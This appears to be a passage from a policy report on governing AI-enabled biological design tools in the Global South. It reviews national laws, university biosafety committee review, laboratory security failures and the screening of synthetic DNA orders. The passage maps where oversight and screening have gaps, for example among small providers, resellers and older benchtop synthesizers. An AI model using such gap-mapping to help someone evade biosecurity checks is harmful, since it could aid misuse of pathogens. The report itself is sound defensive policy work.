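| AI strategy or policy | Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria | Investment, skills, ethics, and the use of AI in public services and business | It treats AI as a digital technology and doesn't consider models that design biological parts |
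| Data-protection law | Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda | The collection, storage and transfer of personal information | It doesn't treat genetic sequences or protein structures as potentially dangerous |
| Biosafety law | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, Zambia | The import, laboratory use and release of modified organisms | Its duties begin when there is a physical organism |
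| Biological weapons law | Botswana | Weapons, and controlled agents and toxins | It doesn't require anyone to check a model or a design beforehand |

Suppose a scientist in Lagos downloads an open-weight tool and uses it to redesign a protein from an animal virus. A data-protection authority has no reason to intervene, because a virus's genome isn't information about a person. The national AI strategy is a plan for government and places no duty on her. The biosafety agency would normally become involved when she asks to make or import something. By then, she would have finished the design and could have emailed it to anyone.

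Nigeria is better placed than most to close this gap. A 2019 amendment to its biosafety act extended the national agency's powers to gene editing and synthetic biology, so the agency might be able to issue guidance on computer-aided design without a new act. Ethiopia would probably find this harder, since its law defines the activities it regulates as imports, exports, transit, contained use and release.

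Responsibility is usually split as well. An environment ministry often runs biosafety, a defence or security body handles biological weapons, and a communications ministry writes the AI policy. If someone broke into a laboratory's computers and altered its sequence data, the laboratory might have to report the break-in to one authority and the biological danger to another, and neither would necessarily tell the other. Appointing one official to pass on such reports would cost very little.

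Governments should limit regulation of biological design to work that aims at dangerous functions, such as helping a virus escape immunity, and to tools that are unusually good at it. The great majority of biological design is harmless, and much of it is medically useful. If a regulator had to license all of it, down to every designed protein, it would either hold up research or approve everything with little scrutiny.

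Masisi and colleagues chose documents for relevance, so their review isn't a full survey of all 54 countries. It examines texts rather than what regulators do. It lists a Ugandan biosafety act of 2017, but although Uganda's parliament passed that bill, President Museveni sent it back instead of signing it. The error doesn't affect the main argument, but it is a reason to check the statute before relying on the review for a particular country's law.

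South Africa shows how fragile the policy process can be. It withdrew a draft AI policy, which would have created a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator, because the draft contained made-up citations. Communications Minister Solly Malatsi said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (CNA, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*). A notice of 12 June 2026 made the withdrawal official (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that Malatsi has promised a new draft by March.

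The withdrawal had nothing to do with biology. Masisi and colleagues found that South Africa's framework didn't consider systems that generate biological designs, so the country lost no biological safeguard. The withdrawal did delay setting up a regulator that could one day have overseen those systems. The rewrite is an easy opportunity to add a paragraph on biological models and say which department should deal with them.

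### India, Brazil and China

India has more of the necessary pieces, including a large biotechnology sector and an AI safety institute. Sarawagi and Namdeo (2026), in *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier*, sort the risks it faces into four domains:

- misuse of biological design tools
- careless or harmful use of language models in dual-use research
- AI-generated falsehoods that disrupt the response to an outbreak
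- cyberattacks on laboratories and biological data

Sarawagi and Namdeo then ask how far three Indian instruments cover these domains. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 protects patients' genomic data but doesn't address the design of organisms. The Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 ethical guidelines require a human to make important clinical decisions but contain little about research outside healthcare. The India AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 come closest. They describe AI as a dual-use technology that matters for national security and call for safeguards inside high-risk models. But they are voluntary and don't create a specific duty to test for biological risks.

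Sarawagi and Namdeo propose adding biosecurity experts to the committee that advises the Indian government on AI policy and developing a national capacity to evaluate models and tools. Both proposals build on existing bodies, and the first needs little more than a few appointments. They also suggest that language models disclose sources and uncertainty, which could help honest users avoid mistakes but would do little to stop malicious ones.

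India also has older laws on physical hazards. Rules from 1989 cover dangerous and genetically engineered microorganisms, and a 2005 act prohibits biological weapons. But in *A Framework for Effective Risk Assessment of AI-Biotechnology Convergence*, Ramakrishnan (2024) found that Indian policy discussions had ignored the misuse of AI-biology tools for weapons, and that the country had no comprehensive biosecurity framework. She noted that India could be a source of harm as well as a victim if someone abroad misused an open tool that Indian scientists had built.

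Ramakrishnan argued that the AI of the time was unlikely to lead to biological weapons, because it couldn't supply hands-on skill, equipment or materials. She also warned that exaggerating the threat can create it. American officials had insisted that biological weapons were cheap and easy to make, and US intelligence found that this helped to interest al-Qaeda in them. She therefore wanted India to stress how difficult such weapons are to make, and to have experts regularly test models by acting as attackers.

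The case for regular testing has held up better than the reassurance, because Anthropic has since placed its strongest model above its CB-1 threshold for help with known weapons. Her warning about publicity still seems fair and gives governments a reason to keep detailed test results confidential.

Brazil relies more on legislation. Its 2005 biosafety law requires official approval for work with genetically modified organisms and requires institutions that do genetic engineering to set up internal biosafety committees. As in much of Africa, these duties cover organisms, not software. Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The Senate's text would require developers of general-purpose models to do a preliminary risk assessment that includes risks to society as a whole. This is closer to oversight of the model than anything in the African strategies.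 Brazil also has more than 200 million people, a market that companies would be reluctant to leave. But it had no binding duty to evaluate models in force by 30 July 2026, the cut-off date for Schwab and colleagues' survey.

Schwab and colleagues studied only civilian rules for general-purpose AI, so their data would exclude a defence ministry's secret testing programme and most rules on specialised protein-design tools. Their results are little help in judging whether Brazil or India could respond to a biological weapon, but more help in judging whether a civilian regulator could make a language-model company test its models for biological weapons risks.

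China differs because it has authority over frontier developers. Its Biosecurity Law classifies biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk, and requires researchers to get approval or register before starting high- or medium-risk work. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and require some providers to pass a security assessment. Neither specifically requires developers to test models for help with biological weapons. However, in softer guidance, a safety framework issued in 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and make these weapons.

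Chinese researchers have begun to test AI models for the risk of misuse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a method from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy. The method considers what a model can do, who might misuse it and under what conditions. The evaluation left out models trained on biological data and language models that operate biological tools, because standard tests for them didn't exist. Newer tests for agents have made that omission easier to fix.

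Chinese decisions matter to other countries in the Global South because Chinese companies release many of the most capable open-weight models, which appeal to laboratories that can't afford American subscriptions. If the Chinese government required companies to test these models for biological risks before release, other countries would benefit too.

### Which tools deserve attention

A regulator with two staff can't examine every biological tool on the internet. The most useful attempt to narrow the list is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. The figures on open-source tools that Chan and colleagues cite come from this survey.

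The researchers searched eight areas, from protein engineering and viral vector design to vaccine design and laboratory automation. The initial pool was 1,131 tools according to Zakaria, or 1,107 according to Chan and colleagues. They selected 57 advanced tools for close study and scored each on abilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it is. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as red, for high concern, and 15 as amber, for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

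The percentages quoted from the index are based on small numbers. The 61.5% of dangerous tools that were fully open, for example, is 8 of the 13 in the red group. The researchers also picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so it would be wrong to say that nearly a quarter of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The index does not estimate how likely an attack is or rate any country's laws.

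Two other results are more relevant to the Global South. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, so a rule that binds only American and British developers would miss some of them. Chan and colleagues also report no correlation in the index between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers were not generally restricting access to the riskier ones. There are exceptions, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, which only selected researchers can use. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

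These findings make it hard to rely on rules designed for chatbots. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Many design tools need far less computation, and Wünn's study notes that training computation doesn't reliably indicate a model's biological risk. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also concludes that these tools will probably need their own policy.

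The index does not publish the names of the 57 tools, presumably to avoid directing attackers to them. This is sensible, but it means a biosafety officer in Lusaka can't look up which tools to ask about. RAND is building an observatory that will keep the assessments up to date, with summaries for the public, detailed results for trusted governments, and a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools. The observatory's value to the Global South will depend heavily on which governments RAND trusts with the detailed results.

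Governments also need to know which of their laws apply to biological AI models. In a small pilot, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) used a three-day hackathon in April to compare protein-engineering models with the rules of two rich countries, the United States and Britain. They linked 42 models to American institutions and 11 to British ones, then examined 14 American and 4 British policy instruments. None of these instruments contained an enforceable requirement that applied when a model produced a protein design. The closest American rules, on DNA orders and risky research, take effect later, when someone orders genetic material or begins a regulated experiment.

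The study had no independent legal review, used only public documents in English, and relied on a dataset that omits some of the best-known protein models. But its main finding helps readers judge the African results more fairly, because the United States and the United Kingdom also wait to intervene until a design is about to be physically made. Those two countries can also rely on company safeguards, government evaluators and many inspectors, while Zambia has a biosafety law and little else. The team hopes to add China, Singapore and EU members next. A version for Kenya or Nigeria would be particularly useful while both countries are still drafting their AI laws.

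## Review of dual-use research and security of laboratories

A biologist in Lusaka or London can design a protein on a laptop without telling anyone. Making the protein requires a laboratory and, at most universities, an application to the institutional biosafety committee. In many countries of the Global South, this committee is the earliest existing check on risky biological work. It also costs little, since members usually review applications on top of their ordinary jobs. The committee's ability to identify risks depends on the questions on its form and its legal authority, and its approval offers little protection if the laboratory itself is insecure.

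### A proposal in front of the committee

The scientist in Lagos who used an open-weight tool to redesign a protein from an animal virus now wants to build a virus that carries the new protein. She hopes it will make a better livestock vaccine.

A researcher starts by filling in a form written by her university. Most of these forms cover the organism and its risk group, the genes she will change, where she will work, her staff's training, and how she will deal with waste, transport and spills. Risk groups run from 1, for organisms that don't make healthy adults ill, to 4, for those that seriously endanger the infected person and the wider community. Masisi and colleagues found that committees in the African systems they reviewed typically judge a proposal by the organism's classification, the staff's qualifications and the safety procedures.

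The reviewers are mostly biologists from the same institution, along with a biosafety officer and sometimes an outside member. They can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. Asking for changes is often the most useful option, because the committee can require a weakened strain or a better-equipped room without ending the research. A refusal normally keeps the researcher out of the university's laboratories, but it doesn't bind a biotech start-up elsewhere. Masisi and colleagues note that small private laboratories may have only general public health rules to follow.

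A researcher in Nigeria who plans to genetically modify a virus needs permission from the National Biosafety Management Agency as well as approval from her university's committee. Once the work begins, she should report accidents and go back to the committee before making any important change to the experiment. The biosafety officer may inspect her laboratory.

It is harder to find out how well committees conduct these reviews in practice. The Academy of Science of South Africa's *Study Highlights Gaps and Opportunities in Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2025) covered 16 southern African states and found that most existing biosafety committees operate inside single institutions, not at national level. The quality of review can therefore vary a lot between two universities in the same city. It can also depend on one energetic person. An event report from the Uganda Virus Research Institute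 credits a single professor with a key role in setting up both the biosafety committee and the animal research committee at Makerere University.

In 2015, an expert panel found that South African laboratories didn't routinely assess the biosafety and biosecurity risks of their research, and that many life scientists there knew little about the laws that applied to them, according to Engineering News' *Study highlights need for collaboration, centralisation in S African biosecurity field*. Conditions may have improved since then, but South Africa has one of the strongest research systems in Africa, so poorer countries have probably had the same problems.

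### Where an AI-assisted design slips through

Our scientist in Lagos answers every question honestly. She names the virus and its risk group, 2, and the committee assigns her a level 2 laboratory. But that risk group describes the natural virus. If the redesigned protein binds well to human cells, the classification may be wrong for the virus she is about to build, and neither she nor the committee would know.

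A careful committee would ask what effect a genetic change is likely to have, and many genetic modification forms include such a question. In a conventional experiment, a researcher could often answer it from published work on the mutation she planned to make. A protein design tool might instead give her 200 candidates, each different from the natural protein at dozens of positions and none described in published work. Her answer would then be much less certain, so the committee needs to know that she used such a tool. None of the instruments that Masisi and colleagues reviewed explicitly requires her to disclose this.

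Splitting the work between countries can also hide the design stage from reviewers. Only the committee where the experiment takes place is likely to see a proposal, and a trusted collaborator abroad may have already finished designing the sequence.

The national laws don't fill this gap, because most of them start with a modified organism.

| Country | Main biosafety law | What brings a project under it | Status |
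|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | National Biosafety Management Agency Act 2015 | Modified organisms and, since a 2019 amendment, gene editing and synthetic biology | In force |
| Kenya | Biosafety Act 2009 | Contained use, import, transit or release of a modified organism | In force |
| South Africa | Genetically Modified Organisms Act 1997 | Development, production, use or release of a modified organism | In force, with later amendments |
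| Ethiopia | Biosafety Proclamation 2009, amended in 2015 | Import, export, transit, contained use or release of a modified organism | In force |
| Uganda | None | Researchers apply to the national science council for a permit | Parliament passed bills in 2017 and 2018; no evidence that either became law |

These laws also tend to miss natural pathogens, so other rules have to cover a Kenyan laboratory that stores anthrax. South Africa deals with this through separate regulations on hazardous biological agents. Nigeria's mandate is broader, but it does not specify whether synthetic biology includes designing a sequence on a computer with no plan to make it.

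The evidence on Uganda needs more care. Masisi and colleagues list an unsigned 2017 bill as an act, and the country's scoring sheet for the Africa Health Security Index is inconsistent. That sheet, GHS Index's *Uganda*, finds no biosafety law, but a few questions later it cites a "Genetic Engineering Regulatory Act, 2018" as the basis for a committee that reviews work on dangerous pathogens. That is the title of the second bill. The first answer is more likely to be right, and anyone relying on the second should ask to see the signed act.

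Uganda does have a working system of research permits, however. Its National Council for Science and Technology reviews research protocols for scientific merit, safety and ethics before it issues a permit. This power comes from the law that set up the council, so it can stop a project without a biosafety act. Uganda also trialled WHO's guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences from August 2023 to July 2024, under the Office of the Prime Minister (WHO, *Piloting of the global guidance framework*, 2025). The trial included a three-day workshop in Kampala intended to establish what dual-use research and security measures the country already had (WHO, *Uganda takes the lead piloting the global guidance framework*, 2023). According to the GHS Index sheet's summary of the results, few people knew about dual-use research and Uganda had no formal national policy on it.

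### What the African scores show

The Africa Health Security Index gives African countries an average of 14.9 out of 100 for biosecurity, 18.2 for biosafety and 1.9 for dual-use research. The first two have improved since 2021. Twelve countries now have an agency responsible for biosafety rules, up from one, and nine more have adopted national rules on transporting infectious substances. Western Africa's biosecurity score rose by 16.2 points, the largest gain of any region.

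Laboratory capacity has grown faster than the rules for running laboratories. In 2026, 76% of countries had a national laboratory that underwent outside quality checks, up from 58% in 2021. The share with a nationwide system for transporting specimens rose from 19% to 56%. Both changes help doctors identify outbreaks, but they also mean that more people handle and move dangerous samples. Only 14 of the 54 countries have biosecurity legislation or regulations, and only ten have biosafety ones.

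Oversight of dual-use research in Africa has barely improved since 2021. No African country had an agency responsible for it then, and by 2026 six did (Djibouti, Malawi, Mali, Rwanda, Seychelles and Uganda). No African country has a law that requires such oversight, and none requires companies to screen DNA orders. Central and Northern Africa both score zero for oversight of dual-use research.

The continental average of 1.9 appears to come entirely from the existence of six agencies. The indicator has two parts, oversight and DNA screening, and the oversight part has three questions. If the parts and the questions count equally, a country with an agency and nothing else scores 16.7. Six countries at 16.7 and 48 at zero give an average of 1.85, which is the unrounded figure that the index reports. Uganda is one of the six, and its score is based partly on an act that probably doesn't exist.

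Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ethiopia are not on the list of six, though each has an established biosafety law and scores above 50 for overall preparedness in the Africa Health Security Index. A country can build a serious system for reviewing modified crops without making anyone responsible for assessing whether an experiment could help someone make a weapon.

Only eight of 54 African countries keep a record of which facilities hold dangerous pathogens, up from one, Cameroon, in 2019 and 2021. Even a record that earns marks may be out of date. Uganda received half marks for an inventory described in a 2019 journal article, which doesn't show whether anyone has updated the inventory since.

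### South Africa's jump from 6 to 54

South Africa's biosecurity score rose by 48 points between 2021 and 2026. The details support a more modest conclusion than the one in the index, which cites the country as an example of what political will and clear priorities can achieve.

In March 2022, South Africa adopted regulations that sort biological agents into four risk groups and make it illegal to handle groups 2 to 4 in a facility that doesn't meet set requirements. The regulations cover containment, working practices and the reporting of failures, and they require training for everyone who works with these agents. Mandatory training, which the 2015 panel had asked for, took about seven years to become law.

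But the 2022 regulations explain only a small part of the increase. GHS Index's *South Africa* (2026) gives the marks for each question, and a simple average of the five parts of the biosecurity indicator comes to 54. On that weighting, the question on facility security, which the 2022 regulations cover, is worth four points. The country gets 20 points for its rules on transporting infectious substances and another 20 for its controls on sending pathogens across borders. Nearly all the instruments behind those 40 points date from 2015 or earlier, including road transport regulations from 2001 and the 1993 law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Since South Africa's total in 2021 was 6, at least 34 of the 48 additional points must come from the transport and cross-border questions.

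The score most likely rose because assessors found older laws they had previously missed, or because revised scoring guidance allowed them to give credit for those laws. The index's panel of experts recommended a substantial set of changes to the questions and guidance in 2023. South African laboratories may well be more secure than they were in 2021, but the jump in the score is poor evidence of that.

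According to the same sheet, the health, agriculture and trade departments each keep their own records of organisms or facilities, but no central database combines them. South Africa scores zero on every question about dual-use research. It also scores zero for checking staff with access to dangerous pathogens, even though its National Health Laboratory Service tells candidates on its careers page to expect criminal record checks. The assessors looked for a rule tied to biosecurity and found none.

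### Other regions and richer countries

Wealthy countries have much the same gap in dual-use oversight as the Global South. The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that 94% of countries, or about 183 of 195, lacked measures such as a law, a responsible agency or a formal assessment of dual-use research. Wünn's study counted 141 countries as the Global South, so more than 40 of the countries lacking these measures must be outside it.

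King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found that only one of the 27 countries with biosafety level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, had comprehensive national measures for dual-use research. A country that can afford such a laboratory should be able to afford a policy on this research. The report also found that biosafety rules were much stronger than biosecurity rules, so even well-funded systems are better at preventing accidents than misuse.

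A European country without a dual-use law may still have experienced safety staff, police who can investigate, and funders that ask about misuse. Lacking such a law is riskier where these other checks are weak.

Only about a dozen countries worldwide had any of these measures in 2021, and none was African. Even if all of them had been among the roughly 40 countries of Southeast Asia, South Asia and Latin America, more than two-thirds of the countries in those regions would have had none. The true proportion was surely higher, since some of the dozen were rich countries elsewhere.

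This is a minimum rather than a ranking, and its data are now five years old. WHO's Joint External Evaluations are more recent for some countries, but they give one score for the national biosafety and biosecurity system and another for training, with no separate score for dual-use research. A country could therefore score well because its laboratories are well run, even if no one reviews the purpose of experiments.

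India and Singapore have more developed systems than most African countries, but their laws, like the African ones, base oversight on the organism involved. India's 1989 rules require institutions that work with engineered organisms to have a biosafety committee, including a member nominated by the government's Department of Biotechnology. This outside member is a sensible protection against colleagues approving each other's work. Singapore's 2005 law on biological agents and toxins controls who may hold the agents on its lists.

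### Two failures of laboratory security

A committee can approve a safe experiment in a laboratory that later loses control of its samples or data. Two African cases show how this happens. The fullest account of both is *Beyond infrastructure*, a 2026 opinion article in Daily Maverick by three members of Brown University's Pandemic Center. They run biosecurity training in Africa, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

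In April 2023, soon after war broke out in Sudan, fighters seized the National Public Health Laboratory in Khartoum, which held samples of polio, measles and cholera. WHO warned that technicians could no longer get in to secure the material, and people feared that a pathogen would escape. There is no public evidence that an outbreak started there, and all three diseases also spread naturally, so the danger was more local than some headlines suggested.

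No biosafety committee could have kept armed men out of the building, but earlier decisions could have limited the damage. A government can keep fewer samples, store them in fewer places and destroy those it no longer needs. It can also keep a current list of its samples outside the building, so that health workers know what to look for after a break-in. In the 46 African countries that don't track these facilities, officials might first have to work out which buildings are a concern.

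In June 2024, a criminal group called BlackSuit remotely attacked South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, which has laboratories in all nine provinces and serves more than 80% of the population. The group used ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and disabled the service's information system for six weeks. Staff sent results on paper and through WhatsApp groups, and tests took twice as long. The attack also put decades of medical records at risk.

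The criminals presumably wanted money and had no interest in pathogens. Even so, a country that can't get its test results on time will be slow to notice an outbreak, whatever its cause. An attacker with other motives could alter results or steal sequence data instead of locking them.

South Africa's biosecurity score would not have revealed this weakness. The GHS Index's question on facility security covers containment, working practices, failure reporting "and/or cybersecurity", so a country can earn full marks without any rules on computer security. South Africa did, and the clauses cited in the Index all concern the first three. Laboratories that use AI tools will keep more of their valuable material as data, so the gap is worth closing in the next edition.

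### More experiments and more accidents

Most discussion of biological AI concerns people who intend harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman (GovAI, August 2026), argues that accidents deserve more attention. Laboratory accidents already happen regularly, in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt advanced work and do it faster, so the total number of accidents could rise even if each experiment became no riskier.

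They are particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors: under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers who work with dangerous material at the edge of the normal rules or outside them. Most of these people mean no harm. A language model may help a small team plan an experiment that was previously too difficult, but the team may still be working with a broken safety cabinet.

The argument is plausible, and it is important for countries where laboratories are expanding faster than oversight. However, it isn't specifically about the Global South, and the authors say only that AI "may" raise the overall risk. AI could also prevent some accidents by replacing physical experiments with simulations or by catching mistakes in a protocol. Settling the question requires better records of accidents, which is why one of the authors' four priorities is a central registry of incidents and near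 misses.

Their other proposals include containment standards for automated laboratories that specify when an experiment must stop, and biosafety checks by insurers, investors and funders. They would also require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before anyone gets access to the most capable biological models. This requirement would give laboratories a strong reason to improve, but it could easily shut out competent scientists in countries where nobody issues certificates that an American company recognises. Funders who support it should pay for certification in those countries first.

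### Asking about AI, and what it would cost

Masisi and colleagues propose revising the committee's application form so that researchers must declare whether they used AI to design the experiment, optimise a sequence or predict a result. National research funders would ask similar questions, and applicants would describe how someone could misuse the work and what they will do about it.

The second is tiered review, which means spending more time on the few projects that need it. A committee would sort proposals by:

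- the risk group of the organism
- how much the AI tool can generate or do on its own
- whether the laboratory makes its own DNA or orders it from a company
- the containment level of the laboratory

A student who uses AI to analyse data from a harmless soil bacterium would go through review almost as quickly as before. A team using an advanced design tool on a regulated pathogen would face a fuller review and have to provide more documentation. The scientist in Lagos falls between the two. Her virus is only in risk group 2, but the tool generated a new version of one of its proteins, which is a good reason to review her project more closely than its risk group alone would suggest.

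On the review form, committees should ask biologists who use AI what they told the tool to improve, how many of the designs they intend to build, and what they will do if one behaves unexpectedly. A yes-or-no question about AI would soon become useless, because nearly every biologist will tick "yes". Asking a tool to improve stability in storage is very different from asking it to improve binding to human cells. Committees should not ask for the sequences themselves, at least at first, because a shared email account full of designs for altered viruses would itself be a hazard.

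None of this will stop a determined liar, and hobbyists and many small firms have no committee to review their work. But it would help honest researchers notice risks they hadn't considered and give the committee a record to consult if something went wrong.

Masisi and colleagues describe the changes as administrative and possible within existing mandates, but they don't estimate how much work the changes would take. Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals a year and 60 of them involve AI. If one member spends ten minutes on each declaration, that takes ten hours a year. If five projects need a fuller review, and each occupies two members and an outside specialist for a day, that adds 15 working days. These numbers are illustrative, but the fuller reviews would probably account for most of the work under any reasonable assumptions.

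A university could easily find the ten hours. A specialist would be harder to find, because few people understand both the virology and the model. A committee could introduce the form immediately and set a high threshold for fuller review until it has identified specialists to consult. If it sent them every AI-assisted project from the start, a long queue would soon form, and researchers would learn to describe their work in ways that avoided specialist review.

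## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Suppose the committee in Lagos approves the livestock vaccine project. The scientist has only a sequence on her laptop, and she needs physical DNA that encodes the redesigned protein to build the virus. Few laboratories make long pieces of DNA themselves, so she will probably order it from a company abroad. That company sees both the sequence and the customer's name, so it has a chance to catch a dangerous design before anyone builds it.

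Screening has to be quick because customers expect fast delivery. Companies can deliver short pieces of DNA within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report from the American research consortium EBRC.

### How a provider screens an order

The provider first uses software to compare the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Many matches pose no danger, because harmful microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. Providers also disagree about what should count as a match. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes how screening has developed. The earliest American guidance covered only sequences found uniquely in regulated pathogens and toxins. Providers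 now more often look for genes that contribute to disease or toxicity, and the most advanced systems try to recognise a dangerous function in an unfamiliar sequence. A 2025 study led by Bruce Wittmann found weaknesses in screening software, and major providers updated their methods afterwards.

The provider also checks the customer. For an ordinary order, it may confirm only that the customer has an institutional email address, a real affiliation and a sensible delivery address. If the sequence is concerning, it can ask for a licence or contact the university's biosafety officer. The scientist in Lagos could send her committee's approval and her permit from the national biosafety agency, so a working committee at home can help her buy DNA abroad.

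A biologist then reviews any order the software flags. In this case, the reviewer would see a protein related to one from a risk group 2 animal virus and would probably ask what it is for. Like the committee, the reviewer would learn more from what the customer asked the design tool to improve than from the name of the virus.

Finally, the provider fills the order, delays it while asking for more information, or refuses it. A refused customer can try another company, so a refusal protects other people only if the provider reports it. American providers can report a suspicious order to the FBI. A provider in a country with no screening policy may not know which ministry to contact, or whether its officials will be familiar with DNA orders.

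### What it costs and who pays

The provider pays for most of the screening, including the software, computers, database updates and reviewer's salary. Customers have to complete paperwork and wait longer for their orders. University biosafety officers have to answer suppliers' questions and keep records.

Small providers find screening costly because much of the expense is fixed. A hypothetical company that fills 1,000 orders a year and employs one reviewer for $30,000 spends $30 per order on the reviewer alone. A company with 100,000 orders and three reviewers at the same salary spends 90 cents. These figures are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, by the American think tank IFP, points out that the burden also grows as DNA gets cheaper, because screening then takes up a larger share of the price.

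A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver sooner, while everyone benefits from the checks its competitors pay for. Zakaria and colleagues cite cost-benefit studies from the United Kingdom and the European Union finding that inaction costs substantially more than screening. This gives governments a good reason to support screening, but not companies, which pay the cost and receive very little of the benefit. Both studies concern rich markets with large suppliers. In a small market, a government that wants screening may have to pay for some of it.

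### Where Southern laboratories get their DNA

The widest count of providers comes from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based organisation that develops screening tools and standards. Its *Global DNA Synthesis Map* shows where providers are, how they screen and which policies apply to them. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers have screening that can be identified from public information.

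Less than 90% of the world's synthetic DNA goes unchecked, because some companies screen without advertising it. Large suppliers are also much more likely to screen, and members of the industry's main screening group account for most of the world market, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The gap in screening is mostly among smaller companies, which matter more in countries that large suppliers serve poorly.

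China has about 34% of the world's synthetic DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. That would be roughly 240 companies, based on IBBIS's total. The rest of the Global South has far fewer large manufacturers. The Africa Health Security Index found that at least seven African countries have active DNA synthesis markets but no law requiring screening. These markets could consist largely of importers, so the seven countries may not all have factories.

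A laboratory in one of these countries has three main ways to get synthetic DNA. It can order directly from a foreign manufacturer, whose home country's rules and company policy determine whether anyone screens the order. It can buy from a local provider, which usually has no legal duty to screen. Or it can order through a local reseller that collects orders and passes them to a manufacturer. In that case the manufacturer may know the reseller but not the scientist, so a useful rule would require the reseller to pass on the end user's name.

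IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries about the providers they used. The researchers reported little or no screening, "largely because few African countries have clear regulations around DNA synthesis". The interviews probably understate how much screening takes place, because customers don't always notice a check when their order passes it. But the interviews suggest that few of these researchers had ever had to explain an order.

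A laboratory could also make DNA itself with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints short sequences on site. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* says current machines are limited to sequences under 120 base pairs and are not yet a practical alternative to ordering from a company. Newer methods are likely to extend that limit. No supplier reviews each job run on a machine in a private laboratory, so any check has to be built into the machine.

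### Rules made elsewhere

Since few Southern governments have rules of their own, their scientists depend on a mixture of voluntary standards and foreign policies.

| Source | Position in 2026 | What it means for a Southern buyer |
|---|---|---|
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | A voluntary protocol under which member companies check sequences and customers | Orders from member companies should be screened, wherever the buyer is |
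| ISO 20688-2 (2024) | The first globally negotiated technical standard on screening, which no country has to adopt | A ministry or local provider can use it as a starting point |
| United States | A condition of federal research funding since November, in full force from October 2027 | Some suppliers will screen more, but they don't have to screen every foreign customer |
| European Union | A proposed law with binding duties, which the EU expects to adopt in 2027 | European manufacturers would probably have to screen exports too |
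| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Screening depends on the supplier |
| China | No national screening policy as of about March | Screening depends on the supplier, though some of the largest follow the industry protocol |

The entries for Europe, the United Kingdom and China draw on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The paper also found no national policy in India, which has the scientific capacity to supply screening to other countries. New Zealand has a bill that would make screening compulsory, but a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms has stalled it.

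The largest recent change is the American policy, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026 to replace a 2024 framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

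The policy also covers "subrecipients", organisations that receive part of someone else's grant, which might include a laboratory in Kampala that works on an American university's project. However, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy takes effect only within the United States, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a story in *Science*. Before October 2027, a Ugandan grants office would do well to get a written answer from its American partner on whether the policy applies.

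Mehta and Hopkins expect American rules to have a much wider effect through trade. American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers will want to keep them as customers. They therefore suggest that American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

That estimate looks optimistic for the current policy. NTI notes that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone but is not required to. Many will, because running two systems is inconvenient. But a small provider in Southeast Asia that sells only to neighbouring countries has no American customers to lose by not screening. Two bills in Congress could extend screening beyond federally funded research, and NTI wants a law combining them to cover suppliers' sales to foreign customers as well. Such a law would do more for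 Lagos than the current policy does.

The policy requires new benchtop machines to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a sensible safeguard, but it could seriously inconvenience Southern laboratories where the internet connection often fails. Gronvall also points out that machines already in use are exempt, and that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back but doesn't require it. Laboratories in poorer countries often rely on second-hand equipment, so some of these older machines may end up there. A government could ask importers to register them, which would cost little while there are still few of them.

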